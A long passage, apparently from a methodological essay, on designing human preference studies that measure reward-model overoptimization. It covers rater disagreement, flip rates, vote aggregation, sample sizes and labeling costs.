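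Two thresholds are therefore enough in theory. In practice, Fang and colleagues found that labeling half of the available replies preserved most of the benefit on RewardBench, though half was still thousands of replies. A reward model or a DeepSeek language model, rather than people, scored the replies, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each reply received one fixed pair of labels from one judge, so the labels do not directly measure how much people disagree about the reply.

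On one dataset, the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2 to 82.1 percent. Fixing the scale's zero and unit cannot explain this gain by itself, because neither affects which reply the model expects to win. The labels probably passed on some of their source's knowledge, as the paper lists 93.1 percent accuracy for that source alone. The method also did better under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but the gold in those tests was another reward model. A human study could still use the idea by asking raters whether each reply in a sample is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

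### Which format suits a shortfall, and which a turnover?

Detecting a turnover requires only knowing which of two levels of optimization gives better outputs, so raters should compare outputs from the two levels directly. Suppose the true win rate against a reference falls from 61 percent at the peak to 57 percent later, a loss of 0.17 in reward. With 400 judgments against the reference at each level, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so the decline could easily be chance. If raters instead spend the same 800 judgments comparing the two levels directly, the earlier outputs should win about 54 percent of the time, and the decline is more than twice the standard error of 0.07. Counting each tie as half a win works well here, and asking about strength of preference can help detect when a few outputs have become much worse.

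Measuring a shortfall requires expressing the human gain in the proxy's units, so comparisons with a fixed reference are the better choice. If the human win rate against the reference rises from 43 to 61 percent while the proxy predicts a rise from 43 to 70 percent, the gains in log-odds are 0.73 and 1.13, a gap of 0.40. With 400 human judgments at each level of optimization, that gap is nearly three standard errors. When only one level of optimization matters, the starting model's own outputs can serve as the reference, provided that the optimized model doesn't win nearly every time. Adding ratings to either design is useful when a developer also needs to know whether the outputs are good enough to release.

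## How should disagreement and error among raters be handled?

In the summarization data that Stiennon and colleagues released, 22 labelers compared two summaries of a post about a road trip and split evenly, 11 to 11. For another pair, all 22 votes went to the same summary. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses these pairs to illustrate how widely agreement can vary within one dataset.

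Raters can split evenly for three reasons. They may make slips, such as skimming a summary or clicking the wrong button, and choose differently than they would if they repeated the comparison carefully. The task may be unclear, so that one rater rewards coverage and another brevity because the instructions mention neither. Or raters may understand the task and judge carefully, but want different things. Collecting more judgments will average out random slips, and better instructions can fix an unclear task. Stable differences in what people want are not errors, and removing them changes the gold reward that the study was meant to measure.

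### Asking the same rater again

One round of votes can't distinguish these causes. Suppose 66 percent of raters choose reply A over reply B. Perhaps every rater leans slightly toward A and would choose it on 66 percent of occasions. Or perhaps 70 percent of raters firmly prefer A, 30 percent firmly prefer B, and all of them slip 10 percent of the time, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, again 66 percent. The two situations look different only when raters judge the pair twice:

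| | All raters lean slightly toward A | Raters hold firm, opposing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two different raters disagree | 45% | 45% |
| One rater changes answer on a repeat | 45% | 18% |
| Difference | 0 points | 27 points |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which raters differ from each other, minus the rate at which they differ from themselves, measures persistent disagreement between people. A rater who chooses A with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p) when asked the same question twice. Two randomly chosen raters differ with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p over all raters. The second probability minus the average of the first is twice the variance of p among raters, which is zero only if everyone has the same p.

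The repeat has to be a fresh judgment, because raters who remember their earlier answers will seem too consistent, and stable differences among raters will seem too large. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore repeated pairs after a long delay and in reversed order. Its raters judged how similar two replies were, not which was better, and their answers were highly stable. They also gave the maximum similarity score in 31 of 32 checks with identical replies, so they were paying attention. Yet the correlation between different raters was 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, so part of their disagreement depended on what the researchers asked.

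Repeat ratings cannot distinguish a stable preference from a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently. Researchers can test for this by clarifying the question and checking whether raters disagree less, or by asking raters for their reasons.

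Raters' stated reasons are useful for finding ambiguous instructions but are weak evidence of why someone made a particular choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online raters to pick the better of two replies and then explain the choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Raters failed to notice in 91 percent of these trials, and many justified the choice with details from the reply they had rejected. The page showed only one reply, which made the swap harder to notice. The result shows that raters can give a specific, plausible explanation for a choice they never made. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong, because the swap came after the raters had chosen.

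Researchers can also record how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was associated with agreement, while long, looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a reply was not associated with more disagreement, which suggests that skimming was not the main cause. Raters may loop through the text because a comparison is hard, so reading patterns can suggest why raters disagree but can't establish it.

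### How often do raters agree?

The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues report depend heavily on what people compared and whether they talked about it:

| Who and what | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Researchers, two varied outputs from one reinforcement-learning model | about 65% |
| Researchers, two outputs from the small supervised model | 73% (± 4) |
| Labelers with researchers, same kind of pair | 77% (± 2) |
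| Researchers, a supervised output against the human-written reference | about 80% |
| Researchers, after discussing the comparisons | about 95% |

Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time overall, with rates ranging from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent. Researchers agreed with each other less often, 73 percent of the time, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two groups could be equally reliable.

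The 95 percent figure suggests that slips and unclear criteria caused much of the researchers' disagreement, because discussion can resolve both. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, because people may give way to a confident colleague and the paper doesn't report how often the researchers agreed on those comparisons before the discussion.

Most preference datasets contain no repeated judgments by the same person, so the flip rate usually has to be estimated from agreement between different people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures this rate directly. Participants compared two replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68 percent). They repeated 73.9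 percent of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6 percent of those marked "slightly better".

Lack of interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since the raters were judging answers to their own questions. But the sample is small, so the 95 percent interval for the 68 percent repeat rate runs from about 57 to 78 percent, and it would be wider if some of the ten raters were much less consistent than others. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could easily be chance. Fewer than 32 percent of the choices may have reversed, because raters could also answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a failure to repeat.

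### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several raters per pair of replies. They called preferences diverging when raters chose different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged for 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite replies in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

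The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair could have several. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
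| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that factors such as complexity, length and vague prompts influenced over 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The frequencies support the first claim better than the second, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and no rater judged a pair twice. People with different tastes may disagree about two replies of very different length, but a tired rater will also sometimes misjudge such a pair. Their definition of disagreement also excludes pairs on which every preference was slight, where errors are probably most common. Each frequency comes from at most about a hundred pairs and could be off by 10 percentage points.

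Even so, the results give good reason not to treat every minority vote as a mistake. They also distinguish causes of disagreement that need different responses. A study can specify what a vague prompt means before raters see it, but raters who like different amounts of detail will probably still disagree unless the instructions say how much to prefer.

### What random flips do to a margin

Suppose careful repetition would settle every comparison, and each single judgment has the same probability f of coming out the other way. If an optimized output deserves to win a share p of comparisons, it wins

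p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5).

Flips therefore multiply the margin, which is the distance from 50 percent, by 1 − 2f. Two raters give the same answer if neither slips or if both do, so they agree at the rate

(1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f).

Solving this for f gives the flip rate that would explain a given level of agreement:

| Agreement | Implied flip rate | Share of the margin that remains | A true 70% win rate appears as |
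|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.23 | 55% | 61% |
| 73% | 0.16 | 68% | 64% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 77% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.03 | 95% | 69% |

At 73 percent agreement, every margin shrinks by nearly a third. The same formula applies to one rater judging twice, and the 68 percent self-agreement in the memory study implies a flip rate of 0.20 if all the changes were reversals.

Estimates of the flip rate f based on agreement between different people tend to be too high, because the formula counts stable differences between raters as slips. This matters when researchers correct a win rate by dividing its margin over 50 percent by 1 − 2f. A measured 64 percent becomes 71 percent with f = 0.16, but only 67.5 percent with f = 0.10. The correction also enlarges the random error, because it divides the margin's uncertainty by the same factor.

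### Is rater agreement a ceiling on accuracy?

Label errors lower a reward model's measured accuracy too. A model that picks the better output 90 percent of the time, tested on labels with a flip rate of 0.25, will match

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent

of them. A perfect model would match 75 percent. Two raters with this flip rate agree with each other only 62.5 percent of the time, so a reward model can match human labels more often than humans match each other.

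This contradicts a common reading of agreement rates as an upper bound on model accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The paper calls this figure "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Its own model is right 65.7 percent of the time, and the paper attributes most of the errors to ambiguous pairs.

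The bound doesn't hold in general. For a given pair of reports, let m be the share of experts who prefer the more popular one (at least one half). A model that always picks that report matches a randomly chosen expert with probability m. Two random experts agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is less than m unless the experts are unanimous or evenly divided. If average agreement is 71.4 percent, the ceiling can therefore be anywhere from 71.4 percent, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, to 82.7 percent, when all pairs are equally contested. If the test labels are majority votes of three, the ceiling could be as high as 92 percent. The model may have far more room to improve than the paper suggests.

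Stiennon and colleagues similarly note that their larger reward model's 66.5 percent accuracy on news summaries nearly matches the labelers' 66.9 percent agreement with each other. That agreement rate is a useful benchmark for replacing one labeler with a model, but nearly matching it doesn't mean the reward model is as good as the labels allow.

### What a majority vote gains

When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. Three independent raters who each give the correct answer 72 percent of the time would reach

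0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81 percent.

Mistakes by the researchers who checked the labels account for most of the difference between 81 and 77 percent, even if the labelers had no shared errors, which a majority vote can't remove. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which implies a flip rate of 0.16. Labelers would then need a flip rate of only about 0.18 to agree with them 72 percent of the time. A majority vote of three such labelers would be wrong about 8 percent of the time and would agree with a researcher on about 78 percent of comparisons.

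The remaining one-point difference is too small to interpret, especially since the 73 percent comes from a different set of comparisons. Labelers may have shared some errors, and some pairs may have been more contested than others. The road trip summaries received 11 votes each, so the majority vote of three new labelers would be close to a coin toss however carefully they judged.

The 5-point gain still required three times as many judgments. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

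### When errors bias the gap

A flip rate that is the same at every level of optimization can't create a false turnover, because it shrinks every margin by the same factor and leaves the order of the levels unchanged. It can still distort a shortfall if the proxy learned from labels of a different quality. Suppose a proxy trained on labels with f = 0.16 predicts a 64 percent win rate. New labels with the same flip rate also show 64 percent, so there is no gap. More careful raters, with f = 0.03, would report 69 percent for the same outputs. The proxy would then seem to underestimate the improvement by 5 points, which could cancel a real gap of that size elsewhere.

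Uneven flip rates are worse because they can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the true win rate against a reference rises from 65 percent under moderate optimization to 68 percent under strong optimization. If the flip rate rises from 0.11 to 0.23 because the outputs become harder to judge, the measured win rate falls from 62 to 60 percent. The results would show a turnover although quality improved, and collecting more judgments would make this false result look more certain. The two flip rates correspond to the researchers' agreement rates of 80 and 65 percent in the summarization study. Those rates came from different kinds of comparison, so they don't show how much harder it becomes to judge outputs against a fixed reference as optimization increases.

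Errors can also favor one side. Let p be the fraction of comparisons in which the optimized output is truly better. Let a be the chance of a rater error in those comparisons, and b the chance when the reference is better. The optimized output then wins p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b of the comparisons. If each output is better equally often (p = 0.5), with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the optimized output wins 60 percent of the time. Raters who miss confident falsehoods make errors of this kind, and a proxy trained on their labels may share those errors.

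Researchers can check for uneven errors by having raters repeat a few comparisons at each level of optimization, which gives a flip rate for each level. The levels should be mixed throughout the labeling period. Stiennon and colleagues worried that labelers' criteria might drift over time, so they included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and the reference in most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, which makes an overall drift unlikely but doesn't rule out that optimized summaries became harder to judge.

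In training data, it also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels before training a small reward model. The model changed its preference on 40 percent of comparisons when the reversed labels were for the closest pairs, and on 23 percent when they were for the clearest pairs. Reversing half of all the labels at random changed only slightly more than the closest pairs did, at 44 percent. Real raters would do less damage because they often pick the better output even when a pair is hard to judge, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

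### Four ways to combine the votes

How researchers combine split votes can change the result as much as the votes themselves. In a hypothetical study, three raters judge each pair, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of preferring the optimized output to the reference, up from 50 percent before optimization. The proxy, trained on single votes, predicts a rise from 50 to 75 percent, a gain of 1.10 in log-odds.

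| Policy | Pairs kept | Human win rate | Human gain | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average all votes | 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 64.8% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 28% | 77.1% | 1.22 | −0.12 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs makes the gap disappear. Raters unanimously prefer the optimized output in 21.6 percent of all pairs and the other output in 6.4 percent, so the optimized output's win rate among the pairs kept is 77 percent. The filter triples the human log-odds and leaves the proxy's prediction unchanged, even though all the pairs are equally contested and the dropped ones differ from the rest only by chance.

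Averaging all the votes suits this proxy because it predicts a single vote. Averaging is also the right choice when raters want different things, because a 60 percent vote share then describes the group accurately and a majority vote exaggerates it. If raters split because of mistakes, 60 percent is too close to 50, and majority voting moves it in the right direction. But the size of that correction depends on how many raters happened to judge each pair. A correction based on the raters' measured flip rate doesn't depend on that number.

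Keeping the full distribution means recording how many raters chose each output, rather than one winner per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that disagreement is often a reproducible sign of different but coherent priorities, and trains model judges to predict the whole distribution. The distribution matters for measuring the gap because reward models often strongly favor one reply when raters as a group don't. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the two replies in contested pairs about as strongly as in pairs where raters agreed. Even where most raters called the replies a tie, one widely used public model gave its preferred reply an average win probability of 76 percent. If the optimized output is usually the one the reward model prefers, these pairs contribute directly to the proxy-gold gap, and a study that drops them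 misses part of it.

Dropping contested items is nevertheless common. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) discarded 15 percent of the items for a reward model benchmark because the raters' preferences conflicted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped ties and slight preferences after its repeat test, leaving 291 of 821 judgments. Its headline accuracy of 72.8 percent therefore applies only to comparisons where people had a strong preference. That may be a sensible test of whether a model can recognize a clear preference, but it can't show how the model performs on a typical pair.

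Filtering can also be circular. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people verify a core set of labels under a strict protocol that required a search engine for factual claims and gave separate guidance for controversial items. They then enlarged the training data by selecting pairs partly by whether existing labels were consistent with their reward models. This can be an efficient way to build a training set, but in a test set it would remove the pairs on which the reward model and the labels disagree, and a test of the gap depends on those pairs.

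The case for filtering labels is weak even for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels made their reward model worse and that leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't help. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons from the same data, chosen for high, low or mixed agreement. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set the lowest. However, the mixed set also most resembled the test comparisons, which were a random sample.

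They also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with factual consistency and 0.29 with coherence, while the mixed model's had correlations of 0.22 and 0.53. Choosing pairs by agreement changed which aspects of quality the reward model followed, and a measurement study that filters its pairs risks the same change in its gold reward.

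Reporting results by group can show differences that an average hides. If 60 percent of raters prefer the optimized outputs 70 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent prefer them only 30 percent of the time, the overall win rate is 54 percent. That looks like a small improvement, even though one group gained a lot and the other lost as much. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, since a search through many small groups will find some large differences by chance. Groups of prompts can matter too. For example, the experts who judged research reports agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

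### Do labels record preferences at all?

All of these policies assume that a label expresses some preference, however imperfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. They argue that researchers should establish whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

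Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57 percent reflected no real attitude and 32 percent a preference formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems.

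This instability is real, but its extent is less clear. The 44 cases include only ratings that changed, so 57 percent is not the share of all ratings that lack an underlying attitude. In PRISM, people's scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 percent of 683 near-identical pairs. The researchers say that choices between clearly better and worse replies probably rest on stable preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most important finding for measurement is that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They argue that ordinary noise models handle such one-sided errors badly. However, part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Removing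 inconsistent raters could then mostly remove lenient ones, who may sincerely see less harm.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that the main danger is the opposite mistake, treating valid differences as noise. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner discarded a reply that most raters had accepted. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, for which both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers.

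The 79 percent figure is weaker support than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65 percent. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. We therefore can't tell from the count whether participants agreed that several answers were acceptable or whether the result was noise. Participants' written justifications are better evidence because they refer to local customs and circumstances, though Wu's experiment is a reason not to rely on justifications alone.

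The two positions are largely compatible, because Ghafouri and colleagues also want to preserve stable differences between people. They disagree with Chua and colleagues mainly about what to presume a split vote means, and the answer may well differ between greetings, recipes and politics. Asking the same raters and different ones to judge a sample of items again would show how much of the disagreement persists, but Chua and colleagues did not collect such repeats.

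An unstable choice can still be a legitimate target. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing reply A on 75 percent of occasions can count as a weak preference, and a developer who wants to predict users' choices in the moment can define the gold reward as that 75 percent. The definition fails when the choice varies with the order of the replies or the wording of the question, because the preference rate then reflects the labeling interface as much as the replies and could change with the study's layout.

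## How many judgments does it take, and what do they cost?

Suppose raters prefer outputs from one level of optimization to those from another in 55 percent of comparisons. In a study with 100 judgments, the observed rate could easily be 48 or 62 percent. The number of judgments needed to tell a real preference from a tie depends mainly on the margin, which is the preference rate's distance from 50 percent.

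### Deriving the rule

With n independent judgments and a true rate near 50 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent. Because the observed rate varies around the true one, a true rate exactly at that threshold would pass the test only half the time. To pass it 90 percent of the time (90 percent power), the true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors out. The margin therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors:

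margin = 3.24 / (2√n), so n = 2.63 / margin².

| True preference rate | Margin | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. Accepting 80 percent power lowers the constant from 2.63 to 1.96, so detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 785 judgments.

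Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With 385 judgments, a study has an even chance of detecting a true rate of 55 percent. The studies that detect it will report about 57 percent on average, because only the half with the highest observed rates reach significance.

The same rule applies to showing that quality did not fall. If the two levels are equal, ruling out a preference rate of 48 percent or less takes about 6,600 judgments. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that optimization did no harm.

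### How large are real margins?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the rule to votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 model pairs with at least 200 non-tied votes, six (17.6 percent) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect.

The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. Six pairs out of 34 are also too few to estimate the share precisely, and the 95 percent interval is roughly 8 to 34 percent.

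Tests of over-optimization usually involve smaller differences, because they compare versions of one model. In AlpacaFarm, the entire human-judged gain from reinforcement learning was 11 points, from 44 to 55 percent. A decline from the peak may be much smaller.

Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 14 percent of comparisons between image generators and 41 percent of those between models that write code. These figures are rough because some comparisons had as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, two equally good models would appear to have a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

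Ties increase the number of comparisons required. Among the closest Arena pairs, the median share of ties was 21 percent, so collecting 506 decisive votes would take about 640 comparisons. Lee drops ties and reports that counting them as half votes increases the required number because it reduces the margin. But half votes also reduce the variance. When the win rate is near 50 percent, the two effects nearly cancel, so both methods need about the same number of comparisons.

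### Can researchers concentrate labels on informative prompts?

Lee proves that if a difference is spread fairly evenly over many types of prompt, no allocation of labels does substantially better than giving each type labels in proportion to its share of the prompts. A disproportionate allocation can help when a few types account for much of the difference. In Lee's method, one first collects a small, equal number of judgments on each type, then collects the rest on the 10 to 30 percent of types with the largest margins. Lee suggests a threshold for these types of at least 1.5 times their proportional share of the total squared margin.

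When tried on existing votes, the method didn't improve statistical power for Chatbot Arena and sometimes reduced it. For MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, it raised average power across 15 model pairs from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Both figures are barely above the significance test's 5 percent false positive rate.

The proxy-gold gap is an average over all the prompts the system will receive, so researchers can't measure it if raters label only the prompts with the largest differences. They can allocate labels unevenly and correct for this by weighting the results, but only if raters label some prompts of every type.

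Choosing a narrower set of prompts has a similar drawback, because it can omit the prompts on which optimization did the most harm. Lee argues that MT-Bench makes differences easier to detect because results vary less between its prompts. For model pairs in both datasets, the median variance between prompts was about 1.5 times larger in Arena. But nearly every Arena vote had its own prompt, so each prompt's win rate was either 0 or 100 percent. The variance of such results depends only on the overall win rate and shrinks as the margin grows, so this variance can't explain why margins differ. A curated set may still give clearer results.

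### Thirty prompts and one rater

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to put legible text into pictures, using a reward from a program that reads text in images. FlowDPO, an existing training method, raised the reading score from 0.59 to 0.70, but the score from HPSv3, a model of people's image preferences, fell from 8.68 to 6.83. Their own method raised both scores, to 0.87 and 9.46.

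They then compared their method with the alternatives on the first 30 prompts of the test set. One of the researchers judged every comparison once for text accuracy and once for visual quality, and could declare a tie.

With 30 judgments, the smallest margin that a study can reliably detect is 1.62/√30, or about 0.30, so the better method would have to win nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If 10 of the 30 were ties, it would have to win about 86 percent of the other 20. An exact test requires at least 21 wins out of 30, and a method with a true win rate of 65 percent would reach that only about a third of the time.

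Han and colleagues report that their method was generally preferred for visual quality and "competitive" on text accuracy. A large visual difference is believable, because the published samples from FlowDPO are noticeably worse. The claim about text accuracy is much less certain, because even a 15–15 split would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 33 to 67 percent.

More prompts would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether other people agree with this rater. A researcher may also recognize the output of their own method, even when the interface doesn't identify it.

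### Direct and indirect comparison

Testing for a turnover takes fewer judgments if raters compare the two levels of optimization directly than if they compare each with a common reference, and the rule shows how many fewer. With a reference and win rates near 50 percent, detecting a 5-point fall between two separate samples takes

n = 3.24² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 2,100

judgments at each level, or 4,200 in all. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fall from 55 to 50 percent against the reference means that the earlier outputs should win 55 percent of direct comparisons with the later ones. Detecting this takes about 1,050 judgments in total.

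The indirect design needs four times as many judgments because it has to estimate two win rates, and the random errors of both affect the difference. Using the same prompts and references at both levels reduces the number somewhat, since a weak reference raises both win rates. If the two results for a prompt correlate at 0.2, about 1,680 judgments per level are enough.

The saving holds only if raters apply the same standard to every pair. Otherwise the direct comparison could show an improvement while the win rate against the reference falls.

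Detecting a shortfall can take equally few judgments if the starting model's outputs serve as the reference. The starting win rate is then 50 percent by definition, and the proxy's prediction takes almost no compute, so only the optimized model's human win rate needs measuring. Detecting a 5-point difference between the predicted and observed win rates takes about 1,050 judgments. With any other reference, the study must also measure the starting model's win rate, which brings the total back to about 2,100 judgments at each level.

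### Using a pilot without counting rater noise twice

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before planning the full study. In one example, a model wins 56 percent of 50 judgments, and the rule gives about 731 judgments for the full study. But a pilot that size has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the model's true win rate could plausibly be below 50 percent. It could also be 70 percent, in which case the full study would take 66 judgments. A pilot can reveal a very large difference, but it's safer to base the size of the full study on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

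A pilot's margin already includes rater noise, because the pilot's raters made the same kinds of mistakes that the full study's raters will make. Researchers should therefore put the observed margin into the rule unchanged. If they shrink it again for a flip rate of 0.16, they will plan for more than twice as many judgments as they need. If they correct the observed 56 percent to an error-free 59 percent before using the rule, they will plan for about 340 judgments instead of the 731 they need.

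The adjustment is needed when the planned margin describes the preference raters would settle on after repeated, careful judging. With a flip rate of 0.16, a settled preference of 55 percent appears as 53.4 percent, and detecting it takes about 2,270 judgments.

### How a flat curve produces a peak

Suppose quality is the same at six levels of optimization, and researchers measure the win rate at each level with a standard error of 2 points, which takes 625 judgments per level. The six results will still differ by chance, and the highest will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Five times out of six, the highest result will come before the last level, and the win rate will then appear to fall by an average of about 3 points from that peak to the last level.

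An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes the researchers chose the two levels without looking at the results. If they always test the highest-scoring level against the last, they will find a "significant" decline in about 9 percent of such flat curves, compared with the 2.5 percent expected if they had chosen the pair in advance.

The simplest remedy is to choose the two levels to compare before collecting any labels. For example, a developer who stops training at step 100 and wants to continue to step 400 can compare those two steps. If researchers don't know where the peak is, they can use a first round of labels to find it, then collect new labels at the apparent peak and at the later level. The second round should use new prompts and new outputs, because chance variation in the outputs, as well as in the judgments, may have affected where the first peak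 appeared. Noise in the first round may lead researchers to choose the wrong level, which makes a real decline harder to detect, but it can't bias the second round toward finding a decline.

### More prompts or more raters?

With a fixed number of judgments, researchers can label many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. If they label n items with k raters each, the variance of the average is

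variance = (item variance + rater variance / k) / n.

An item is a prompt with its pair of outputs. Item variance measures how much the share of raters preferring the optimized output varies between items. Rater variance is the remaining variation among judgments of the same item. When the win rate is near 50 percent, the two add up to about 0.25.

Suppose item variance is 0.05 and rater variance is 0.20. Then 1,200 judgments give:

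| Raters per prompt | Prompts | Standard error | Judgments needed to match one rater per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.4 points | 1,200 |
| 3 | 400 | 1.7 points | 1,680 |
| 6 | 200 | 2.0 points | 2,400 |
| 12 | 100 | 2.6 points | 3,840 |

For a given number of judgments, using one rater per prompt always gives the most precise estimate of the average, because extra raters reduce only the rater variance, while extra prompts also reduce the prompt variance. Measuring agreement or the flip rate still requires repeated ratings, but researchers can collect them on a subset of the prompts.

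The calculation changes when new prompts are expensive. The most efficient number of raters is then roughly

k = √[(rater variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a judgment)].

For chat prompts that cost almost nothing to obtain, the calculation again gives one rater per prompt. Expert tasks cost far more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with professionals in 44 occupations on tasks such as legal documents and spreadsheets. At median wages, the professional's version of a task cost $361 on average, and a first review of a model's version cost $86. With the variances above, those prices would justify about four raters per task.

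Several judgments of the same prompt form a cluster, and an analysis that treats them as independent reports too small a standard error. If each prompt has m judgments and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of judgments is the actual number divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In GDPval, three experts graded each of three outputs on 220 tasks, which gives 1,980 judgments per model, nine for each task. If judgments on the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,980 are equivalent to about 760 independent judgments, and the standard error is 1.8 points instead of 1.1.

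Lee found that allowing for such correlation made practically no difference in the Arena data. That result doesn't apply to studies with repeated prompts, because over 99.9 percent of the prompts for each well-sampled Arena pair had just one vote.

Judgments from the same rater also form a cluster. If ten raters make 100 judgments each, a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 between judgments from the same rater reduces the 1,000 judgments to about 500 effective ones. With a single rater, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many comparisons that person makes. Researchers can allow for both kinds of clustering by resampling whole prompts and whole raters when they calculate the confidence interval.

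### What one judgment costs

Time per judgment affects cost more than hourly pay does. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues paid $0.25 per pair in 2023 and expected each comparison to take about a minute at most. The median worker earned $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. The 805 judgments cost $242, or $0.30 each. The 20 percent above the workers' pay is consistent with a platform fee.

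Crowd work on harder material cost more per judgment in 2026, even at lower hourly pay. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests model judges on very long videos, paid workers an average of $8.23 an hour. Their median times were 7 to 11 minutes. If those are times per comparison, each judgment cost $0.96 to $1.51.

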